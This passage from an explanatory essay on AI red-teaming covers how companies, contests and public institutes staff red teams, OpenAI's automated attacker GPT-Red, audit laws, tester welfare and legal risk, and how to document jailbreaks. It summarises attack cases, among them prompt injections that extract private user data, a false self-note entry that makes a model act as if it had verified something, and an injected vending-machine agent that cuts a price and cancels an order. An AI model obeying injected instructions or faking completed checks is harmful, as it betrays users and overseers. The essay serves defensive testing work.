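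Long conversations also need some adjustment. Scale scores each conversation as a whole because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, but later messages often make sense only after reading the model's earlier replies. A reviewer could reveal the transcript one turn at a time and record what the user seems to intend before reading each reply. For the guessing pupil, the reviewer would first record "unclear" and change that a few messages later. This would take longer, and nobody seems to have tested it, so it is probably best kept for training and disputed cases.

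A team can check whether this works by having two reviewers independently label a sample of alarms every month and calculating kappa. The sample shouldn't come from all traffic, because with one attack in 1,000 conversations, two reviewers could pass everything unread and agree more than 99% of the time.

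## How companies and public institutes staff their red teams

An organisation can employ permanent red teamers, invite outside experts to test a model before release, or pay for results through a contest. Some governments have also set up institutes that test companies' models. Most of the published detail comes from the organisations themselves, and none of these accounts compares what two differently staffed teams found in the same model.

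### A permanent team inside the company

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or nearly two a month.

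The best reason to keep a permanent team is that it learns how the company's products fit together. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompt injections in a language scarce in training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Someone hired for a week to try jailbreaks in a chat window would probably not have got that far. In another operation, the flaw was in an outdated component of a video product, not in the model. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to reach internal systems.

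However, security staff can't judge everything they get a model to produce. The team uses language models to score answers. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this works for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about weapons. In several operations, neither the team nor a model could assess how dangerous an answer was, so the team asked subject experts. Without them, it would have had no good way to rank the alarming answers.

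Microsoft's own results give weaker support for hiring people who know other languages and cultures. The team tested Phi-3.5, a family of models safety-trained only in English, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But all three languages have plenty of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for rarer ones. A translated test also keeps the original author's idea of harm. An English-speaking tester may not know that a certain nickname is an insult, or that a rumour about a particular temple has started riots, and a translator has no reason to add either to the test.

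The team also needs people who can judge emotional harm. It has tested how chatbots respond to users who have lost someone, want mental health advice or say they intend to hurt themselves. These users aren't attacking the model, and a reply that follows every written rule can still harm them. Microsoft is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give testers a scenario, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a description of the possible harm to the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that only people can assess the full range of such conversations. They may be right, but they don't report how often their testers agree with each other.

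They give no budget or headcount either, though some of the work is clearly laborious. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary or a boss without stating their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the people in them by hand. As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that writes variations on prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. A permanent team may also come to share its colleagues' assumptions, the problem that Ren and colleagues heard about in China.

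To limit conflicts of interest, Microsoft separates finding flaws from fixing them. The red team only identifies risks, so its members have no reason to overlook a flaw to avoid fixing it. Product teams have the resources to make repairs, and the company's Office of Responsible AI helps define what counts as harmful. But everyone involved still works for Microsoft, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many findings the product teams acted on.

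### Outside experts invited before a release

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses them. Staff first list the open questions about a model and the people who might misuse it, then use that list to decide whom to invite. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science and cybersecurity, while experience of misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3. OpenAI also considers age, gender, education, location and languages. The outsiders may be individuals, academic groups or specialist companies, and they can suggest areas that the staff overlooked.

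OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will attack. A version without safety measures shows early on what the model can do, but it is awkward to use, and the results may be out of date by the time of release. A version with some safety measures lets testers try to get past its refusals, and a nearly finished one lets them test the filters as well. Only the released product includes everything users face, such as the company's monitoring, but by then a failure may already have hurt someone.

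The choice of model version and interface affects who is worth inviting. A chemist judging what a model knows will get more done with a version that doesn't refuse, but a jailbreaker's skills would be wasted on it. OpenAI has given some testers direct programming access, which suits people who write code, and others a platform that shows several answers side by side, which is probably easier for a doctor or a lawyer.

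Outsiders are especially valuable when a product is so new that no benchmark exists. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice, a failure that few people would have thought to test for. Testers of an earlier image generator got past its filters with harmless descriptions of things that look like sexual content, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. OpenAI chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often a campaign finds something important. Testers' work can also be useful after a campaign ends. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write variations on the testers' prompts and turned them into a test it could easily repeat.

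Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. Experts also become harder to find as models become more capable, because judging the models' answers takes more knowledge.

Inviting outsiders reduces some conflicts of interest, since an outside chemist's career doesn't depend on the launch date. But OpenAI chooses the testers and the model version they see, then decides whether a finding breaks its policy or whether the policy should change. Testers who hope to be invited back have a reason not to be too difficult. Seeing an unreleased model also gives a researcher or entrepreneur a head start on competitors, a problem that Ahmad and colleagues call "picking early winners" and leave unsolved. They think red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the company, which would make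 it harder for the developer to explain away a bad result.

### Paid contests

Gray Swan, the security company whose contest Dziemian and colleagues analysed, recruits through its Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models. Its first contest, in autumn 2024, had 631 participants and $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). On 20 October 2026, the company relaunched the site with a $300,000 contest in prompt injection against agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the contest, and that new scenarios would appear every week until 2 November.

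Contests can find people whom recruiters would overlook. The best performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. By June 2025, the company had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from among the participants, all of whom it had already seen at work (Gray Swan, 2025). The new Arena adds exercises for beginners, training certificates and a route into paid testing for top performers.

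Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. He also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Kahn puts Gray Swan's community at about 15,000 people, based on its chat channel, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises more than 23,000, but neither figure measures how many of them can break a current model.

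A contest's prize rules affect which attacks it misses. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, an earlier contest, a participant could score only once for each forbidden behaviour on each model, and speed decided ties. After succeeding once, a participant had no financial reason to look for a second route to the same failure, although the developer needs to close both. Contests also require work as well as prize money. Gray Swan has to build realistic environments, check that agents can't escape from them, and watch what the agents do. It requires a person to direct each agent, and it bans participants who ignore an agent that misbehaves.

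Contests involve several conflicts of interest. The sponsors include developers whose models Gray Swan tests, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes products for automated attack and for protection. A company that sells protection gains when models look weak, but one that works for developers also has to keep them happy. Outside judges can help, and the UK and US government institutes both judged a 2025 contest, according to Gray Swan (2025). NIST reports that the US institute later analysed contest data with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers. This joint analysis is useful but less independent than outside judging.

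Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes using models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign nondisclosure agreements. The public Arena includes only models with their safeguards on. For a developer, the public contest is partly a way to assess over time who is suited to the private ones.

### Public institutes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, with a deadline of 30 September 2026, was for research scientists to choose the questions and design experiments, and research engineers to build the systems that run the experiments. The institute wanted people who had hands-on research experience with language models, had published papers at leading conferences and wrote clean code. Experience of red teaming was a bonus. The work includes building automated attacks, studying how attackers tamper with training data, and writing reports that developers can act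 on.

These criteria make sense for a team that has to invent new methods, but they would probably exclude the Melbourne lawyer. The Alan Turing Institute, another British public body, has advertised a security research post for which a record in contests or vulnerability reporting counts alongside publications. That rule seems better for the part of the job that involves attacking models, because a contest record at least shows that the applicant has broken something.

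A public institute can test and compare unreleased models from several companies, and it has no product to sell. It can also consult national security experts whom a company couldn't easily hire. But it has to compete with developers for staff. The UK's AI Security Institute advertises salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, and at the top level nearly half is a special allowance added to civil service pay. Applicants need security vetting, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

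The Misuse Red Team focuses on dangerous capabilities, so it is unlikely to notice that a pharmacy's chatbot gives bad advice about ibuprofen. A team of published researchers may also be short of people skilled at long, manipulative conversations, though the institute can draw on outside groups such as Gray Swan.

Public funding gives the institute some independence, but its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the team may work with people still at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of this is unavoidable, because the people who know these models best have often worked on them. The advert sets out vetting requirements but no waiting period before someone tests a former employer's model. The institute may have internal rules on this, and publishing them would make its results easier to trust.

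### What OpenAI has given to GPT-Red

Since 2026, OpenAI has done some of its red teaming using GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models, mainly with prompt injections. OpenAI describes the training in *GPT-Red*. Its researchers built simulated tasks such as browsing the web or reading email. For each task, they specified what the attacker could change, such as the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red sent an attack, received the target's response and tried again.

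GPT-Red was rewarded when it caused a real failure, and the defending models were rewarded when they resisted the attack and still completed the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could be rewarded for refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI has handed the mass production of attacks to GPT-Red because people could never write them fast enough to train a model. GPT-Red is also good at finding the most effective version of an attack. In a recreation of a 2025 contest, it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants, though contest participants include many beginners.

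One attack GPT-Red discovered inserts a false entry into the notes a model writes to itself while working, so that the model acts as if it has already checked something. This worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate group of researchers told MIT Technology Review, for its article *Meet GPT-Red*, that it had found a very similar attack for a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI believes GPT-Red found it first, but people could evidently find it too.

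Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. But MIT Technology Review reports that when OpenAI tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, the kind a determined attacker would use, just under 23% succeeded. GPT-5.6 was also trained against GPT-Red, so its resistance to GPT-Red is weaker evidence that it can resist attackers who think differently.

Human red teamers are still needed alongside GPT-Red, which is weak at attacks that take a back-and-forth conversation and at using images. They look for attacks it misses and give it new ones to vary. They also design its tasks and define what counts as success, which is easy only for some failures. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel a customer's order. It is easy to check whether a price has changed, but harder to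 judge whether a reply is cruel to someone in mourning. A team with a tool like GPT-Red needs fewer people to write variations on known attacks, and can spend the money saved on long conversations, new scenarios and judging harm.

### What the rules demand of evaluators

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted, applies to developers that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. The outsiders need relevant academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The developer gives them adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations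 and the version with the fewest safety measures.

The Code lets a developer skip outside assessment if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. If Fredrikson is right that capable people are getting scarcer, developers may use the second exception more often. The Code also covers developers' own teams. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, based a template for developers' safety policies on the Code and included a separate heading for qualified evaluation teams.

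From 1 January 2029, a California law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" unless they have joined a state registry. The people on an audit must collectively have the knowledge and skills it needs, including any specialist expertise. The law prescribes no exam, and the registry must carry a statement that a listing is not an endorsement.

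Its rules on independence are more precise:

- Auditors can't have a financial, business or employment interest that would impair their judgement, though they can accept a reasonable fee.
- They can't assess their own work, such as a control they designed for the client.
- They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.
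- Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.

The final law lets auditors start negotiating for work with the client as soon as their part in the audit is over. This is considerably weaker than an earlier draft, which would have barred them from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's own standards on independence and competence.

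A covered audit is an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a jailbreaking exercise probably isn't one by itself. Most red teamers therefore won't have to register, although an auditor might hire them to test whether a required safeguard works.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The auditor and developer can't have any financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, and the fee can't depend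 on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

The bill's first version was vaguer about who could be an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming one. Legislators then added criteria, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that an auditor must now have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

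That rule excludes the neighbour, but it is based on the firm's hiring record rather than anyone's ability, so an accounting firm that has used the right subcontractors could qualify. None of these rules appears to require an evaluator to have broken a model, and a developer whose model is easy to jailbreak could pass an audit of its procedures. Companies that want to know whether their safeguards work will still have to test evaluators with a trial task.

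### An illustrative plan for a firm with one chatbot

This plan is an invented illustration, and its numbers are rough guesses. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys its model from a large developer and expects 20,000 customer conversations a month. It doesn't need a permanent red team, because it has one product that changes a few times a year. Before launch, it might buy or set aside 80 days of work:

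| Role | Days | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test lead, an employee | 30 | Assigns topics, runs free tools such as garak and PyRIT, and checks repairs |
| Two attackers on contract | 20 | One is good at long conversations, and the other speaks the customers' second most common language |
| Penetration tester | 10 | Attacks the links to customer accounts and prescription records |
| Two pharmacists | 12 | List what a safe answer must contain, and rate the failures |
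| Mental health nurse | 3 | Tests how the chatbot responds to people who ask about overdoses |
| Five shop staff | 5 | Spend a day each asking what customers really ask |

The test lead should report to the chief pharmacist, since the manager responsible for the launch has a reason to play down bad news. The contractor that built the chatbot shouldn't supply the attackers or the penetration tester. The chain should pay the attackers by the day, because a bonus for each finding would encourage them to submit many versions of the same one, such as the paracetamol dose.

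If money runs short, the chain should cut the contract attackers before the pharmacists. Shop staff can find many of the failures that ordinary customers will run into, but only a pharmacist can reliably tell which of those failures could put someone in hospital.

After launch, the attackers and a pharmacist would return for two days whenever the model or its filters changed. The chain would also need people to read alarms. It would get about 418 a month, assuming the same detector and attack rate as in the earlier false-alarm example. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 21 hours a month, which two trained employees could share.

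### An illustrative plan for a frontier developer

This second plan is also invented. The developer releases a major model every few months, sells agents and has a permanent red team of 24:

| Role | People | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the team | 1 | Reports to an executive who isn't responsible for launch dates |
| Attackers with a security background | 5 | Test agents and the software connected to them |
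| Attackers from any profession | 5 | Work on long conversations, images and speech, where automated attackers are weaker |
| Researchers and engineers | 6 | Build and run the automated attacker |
| Scenario and scoring staff | 4 | Define what counts as success, and measure the scorers' mistakes |
| Findings managers | 3 | Merge duplicates, follow up repairs and retest them |

All attackers should pass a trial task on an unfamiliar model, whatever their qualifications. The developer would also keep about 15 subject experts on call for a few days a month, in fields such as biology, chemistry, medicine and mental health. For each major release, it would hire two testers for each of ten languages so they can check each other's judgements.

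Subject experts would start with an early version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to find out what information it can provide. The automated attacker would run throughout safety training, and the human attackers would take over once the filters were in place. About six weeks before release, a public institute or an independent company would get both the nearly finished product and the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer should agree in writing beforehand on the outside testers' access, so that it can't restrict that access when the results look bad.

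Once or twice a year, the developer would sponsor a public contest to jailbreak a model with all its safeguards on. The contest should offer prizes for new ways to produce a known failure and for jailbreaks on dull topics. The best contestants could join the next private exercise, where the permanent team would benefit from working with people who don't know how the model is supposed to behave.

The annual auditor should be a firm that did none of this testing. A firm that ran the outside red teaming and also audited the developer's safeguards might have to judge its own assessment, which California's law will forbid. The developer should also record when employees leave and what they were responsible for, so that the auditor doesn't assign former employees to inspect their own work too soon after they leave.

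## Protecting red teamers from psychological and legal harm

Both staffing plans list the days of work but don't allow for how the work may affect the people doing it. In the pharmacy's plan, a mental health nurse spends three days pretending to be customers who are thinking about an overdose. She writes what such a person might write and reads the chatbot's replies. The frontier developer's attackers would do similar work for years. Some of the outputs a developer might want them to test for are also illegal to create.

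### Reading the output and playing the part

Some of the strain on red teamers comes from reading or looking at disturbing material, as it does for content moderators, who remove abusive posts from social media. But red teamers also have to act as someone who wants the material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red teamers who pose as a harasser or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would do, and then judge how harmful the model's answer is. They may first have to study how real hate groups behave.

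Unlike a moderator who deletes a threat, a red teamer asks for one to be written. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) think this difference matters because of moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Red teamers harm nobody and have a good reason for every prompt, but to succeed they must think of something vile that works. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues suggested the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

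### How much of the evidence comes from red teamers

Researchers have collected little data on red teamers themselves. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few if any studies in their field had investigated red teaming, which nondisclosure agreements often keep secret.

In one of the few measurements of red teamers' well-being, Ganguli and colleagues gave Anthropic's crowdworkers several questionnaires. According to Pendse and colleagues, the workers felt positive about the task. However, Anthropic had consulted online safety specialists about how to protect them, so the result may not hold for people who work without such protection.

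The findings from interviews are more worrying. Pendse and colleagues cite a study, also led by Zhang, in which red teamers described guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. They felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. These accounts are good evidence that some red teamers suffer, but not of how many. The papers by Gillespie, Pendse, Zhang and their colleagues are also not fully independent, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote all three.

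There is more research on moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress. They also write that "only 93.1%" had moderate to severe distress, but the word "only" suggests a slip, so the figure isn't reliable without checking the original. Other studies found insomnia, depression, anxiety and substance abuse among moderators. These findings apply fairly directly to a red-team grader who reads harmful answers all day. But moderators may screen thousands of images or videos a day, while many red teamers read text, one answer at a time, so the rates for moderators may overstate the risk from reading alone.

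The comparisons for the strain of playing a part are more distant, because they involve people who have killed, whereas red teamers only type. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had not, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had experienced. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety.

In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but they showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. So it's plausible that typing cruel things to a chatbot is stressful, but stress during an experiment isn't evidence of lasting harm. Some actors who played depressed or seriously ill patients for medical trainees developed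 similar symptoms in daily life, though we can't tell from individual cases how common this is.

Red teamers' accounts support the claim that the work can cause distress, but estimates of how often the distress occurs and how long it lasts have to come from other occupations.

### Which safeguards have support

Pendse and colleagues propose protecting red teamers with safeguards used by actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators. They argue by analogy and don't test the safeguards on red teamers, so most of the evidence concerns other kinds of work.

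The right to stop is the cheapest safeguard and needs the least evidence, because nobody should have to prove harm before declining to role-play a child abuser. It should cover refusing a topic in advance as well as ending a session midway. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be able to refuse. The right only works if people who use it keep their pay and their next assignment, which is another reason to pay attackers by the day.

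Limits on exposure have somewhat better support, because more frequent exposure was associated with more distress in the survey of moderators. This doesn't prove that exposure caused the distress or establish a safe number of hours. Conflict journalists treat distressing material like radiation, where the dose matters, and write down their own warning signs in advance. These signs vary from person to person and might include drinking more, missing deadlines, sleeping badly or doubting that the work has any point. A red teamer could make a similar list and agree with a colleague what to do when the signs appear.

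The case for rotation comes from a study of social workers, which recommended varied caseloads to prevent exhaustion from rote work with little visible effect. This supports variety, but moving someone from suicide to terrorism may do little to reduce their exposure to distressing material. A better rotation would include work that isn't distressing, such as testing whether the pharmacy's chatbot leaks customer records. Having attackers and reviewers swap roles would help only if the transcripts reviewers read were milder.

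Software could let a grader reach a verdict without seeing everything, either by blurring an image until the grader chooses to reveal part of it or by replacing it with a written description. The virtual Milgram experiment offers indirect evidence that text-only review should reduce the strain without removing it. Participants still showed some stress when the woman appeared only as text, but less than when they could see and hear her. Text-only review is also less accurate, because a grader can't judge from a description how realistic a fake photograph is. A team could use descriptions to sort the clear cases and show the images in doubtful cases to graders who have agreed to see them.

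To separate themselves from a role, actors "de-role" by reminding themselves who they are apart from the character, and debrief by discussing with others how it felt to play it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers use a separate username or computer profile for attacks, and talk regularly about how an attack felt as well as why it worked. The support for de-roling comes mostly from custom, but Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which moderators benefited from the support of people in similar jobs. A nondisclosure agreement can make red teamers afraid to discuss anything at all, so it should state that it covers attacks and outputs but not their feelings about them.

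It is hard to judge clinical support by how many people use it. Nobody consulted the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON exercise, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may need help but not ask for it because they feel ashamed, worry about their jobs or have targets to meet. If employers monitor testers' moods, the records can become a form of surveillance and increase the employer's liability, so therapists should report nothing about individuals to the employer. Therapists should also know what red teaming involves, so that testers don't spend the first session explaining why their job requires them to ask a model for harmful material.

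Protecting red teamers from psychological harm may also make their results more reliable. Moderators tend to become less sensitive to distressing content over time, which helps them cope. But a red-team grader who has read hundreds of threats may start to rate them as less serious than a newcomer would. A team could check for this by having experienced and new graders rate the same sample before it treats lower ratings as evidence that the model has improved.

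### Contractors, volunteers and contest entrants

Permanent staff usually have some job security and often a counselling scheme, but many other red teamers have neither. According to Gillespie and colleagues, AI companies increasingly pass red teaming to outside suppliers, often overseas, which makes it harder to trace who does the work and to enforce labour protections. Some outside experts receive free use of a model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Crowdworkers and volunteers get only the protection the organiser chooses to offer.

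Contests add an incentive to keep working with upsetting material, because an entrant who stops gives up the chance of a prize. If the event is online, the organisers may never know that someone stopped for this reason. Organisers can reduce the pressure by letting entrants choose their topics and by offering equal prizes for milder topics.

Red teamers from groups that are often stereotyped need particular care. They may be the best testers for harm to their own group, but that work means prompting a model to produce insults aimed at them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such arrangements easily become exploitative. An employer should at least pay these testers as experts and let them work on other topics too.

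Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body modelled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Actors can qualify for its health insurance by earning about $27,540 or by working more than 106 days, which needn't be consecutive. A similar scheme would suit red teamers who work briefly for several companies, none of which would otherwise owe them anything. But companies would have to contribute, and red teamers will find it hard to make them do so because they can't easily discuss their jobs.

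Any effect on retention and skill is an inference. If the best red teamers do feel worst about themselves, they have the most reason to leave, and their teams then lose a feel for models that isn't in any training manual. Contractors may leave before they develop that feel.

Automation could make the remaining work harder to bear, because tools such as GPT-Red leave people with the long conversations and the judgements about cruelty. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that automation may divert resources from the well-being of the red teamers who remain. A developer that shrinks its human team shouldn't assume that it can cut support in proportion.

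### Permission to attack

A red team's legal protection depends largely on what the system's owner has permitted. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a tester without permission may lose an account or face a claim for breach of contract. Criminal laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also forbid accessing computers without authorisation. Persuading a public chatbot to write something offensive seems unlikely to break these laws, but using a prompt injection to extract records from a connected database might.

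A pharmacy chain can permit a penetration tester to attack its own chatbot, but not the servers of the company that developed the model or the firm that hosts the prescription records. Before the tester starts, the chain should get written consent from each system's owner, listing the systems, accounts, methods and dates covered. The tester also needs the name of someone to call if an attack reaches a system that isn't on the list.

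Contest entrants usually have permission to attack only the models in the contest. An entrant who tries a winning attack on the same company's public product probably doesn't have permission. Most of the early red teamers Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time, so they may have had no permission at all.

### When the output itself is a crime

An owner's permission doesn't make an illegal output legal. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Britain extended its law on indecent photographs of children in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs. A 2009 law covers some images that don't look like photographs. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such a picture could therefore commit the same offence as someone who wanted it.

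In November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) acknowledged that this liability prevented developers from testing their models' safeguards. It announced that ministers would be able to authorise developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. It also promised a group of experts to help design precautions against leaks and to support the researchers' well-being.

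The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government, and section 111 came into force on 29 June. That section allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence, but it doesn't protect anyone automatically. A tester needs both regulations that create the defence and an authorisation under them, and should confirm both with a lawyer before testing.

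The regulations can cover tests of whether someone built or adapted a system to create prohibited material, and tests of whether an ordinary system could be used to create it. The second kind matters more to most developers. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. The regulations can also make it a crime to breach the conditions.

The defence could apply to text as well as images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that it would extend to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. But the Act's list includes no terrorism or explosives offences, so a tester who looks for bomb-making instructions would need other legal protection.

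The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says that ministers could use the testing defence to let suitable organisations hold such models to study them.

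Even with regulations in place, the power would allow testing but not require it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, wanted testing to be compulsory. Her concern seems justified, because a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce does not have to apply.

A team without authorisation should exclude this material from its tests and tell every tester so in writing. Testers also need instructions for when a model produces an illegal image nobody asked for. A sensible rule is to stop at once, make no copies and call a named lawyer, since pasting the image into a finding could be another offence.

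### The United States and safe harbours

US federal law also prohibits creating and possessing child sexual abuse material, including some computer-generated images. A British authorisation would not protect a tester in the US, so a company with staff in both countries has to decide where each test takes place and who can see the results.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy covers research into security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's racist advice counts as one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account.

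Safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules, are meant to fill this gap. In 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against such testers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more in daily work, because a company's monitoring should detect repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, and a suspended account ends the research even if nobody goes to court.

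Companies reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be testers. Clear conditions would make such claims easier to check. A company could ask testers to register an account in advance, stay within named systems, stop if they come across private data, and report failures to the company first. Someone outside the company should settle disputes about good faith, so that it can't withdraw protection because a finding is embarrassing.

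A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A pharmacy chain could promise not to sue a customer who jailbreaks its chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model could still close the customer's account. Neither company can promise that the police will ignore an illegal image, so testing for child sexual abuse material needs legislation.

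## How to write the record of a simulated jailbreak

When a red teamer has made a model fail, other people need a written account of what happened. They need it for at least five purposes, and each depends on different information:

| Purpose | What the reader needs most |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the failure | The exact version and set-up of the system, and every step of the attack |
| Fixing it | The weakness behind it, and which part of the system failed |
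| Retesting after the repair | How often the attack worked before, how the team scored it, and what result would count as fixed |
| Training reviewers | The full conversation, the type of attack, and how sure the original reviewers were |
| Deciding on a release | Who could be hurt, how badly and how often, and who is responsible for the repair |

It helps to divide the record into a short summary, a set of technical fields and an attachment with the conversation. A manager deciding on a release needs the summary because they won't read forty transcripts, and engineers need the technical fields because they can do very little with just the words "high severity".

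### Microsoft's scheme and the ATLAS catalogue

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain the fixed headings that Microsoft's red team uses to describe its operations. The *system* is the whole product under test, not just the model. The *actor* is the person the red team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary customer. *Tactics* are the stages of the attack, *techniques* are the methods used at each stage, and the *procedure* is the list of steps for repeating the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that made the attack possible, and the *impact* is the harm that could result.

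One of their examples concerns a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The actor is an adversarial user, and the procedure is to write malicious instructions across a picture and send it to the model. The weakness is insufficient safety training, and the impact is illegal content. With these headings, the writer has to separate things that are easy to run together. If the record said only "You can trick it with a picture", it would describe a technique, but an engineer wouldn't know what to repair and a manager wouldn't know why it matters.

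The team records tactics and techniques using names and numbers from public catalogues where it can. The main catalogue for AI is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, such as Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and Exfiltration (stealing data). It labels techniques Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Users can filter by these labels to separate emerging threats from mature ones (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). With shared numbers, a team can search its own records for earlier cases of a technique, and two organisations can compare findings without first agreeing on vocabulary.

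MITRE now updates the ATLAS catalogue every month. The tactic that Bullwinkel and colleagues call "ML Model Access" is now called "AI Model Access". CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release and recommends citing the release, since the total keeps growing. A record of a simulated jailbreak should also cite the release it uses.

The record also has to name the method, because a single ATLAS number can cover methods that need very different repairs. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* technique (AML.T0054), for example, covers nine common ways of wording a prompt, including fiction, role play and gradual escalation. It also covers software that generates prompts, and direct changes to the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour).

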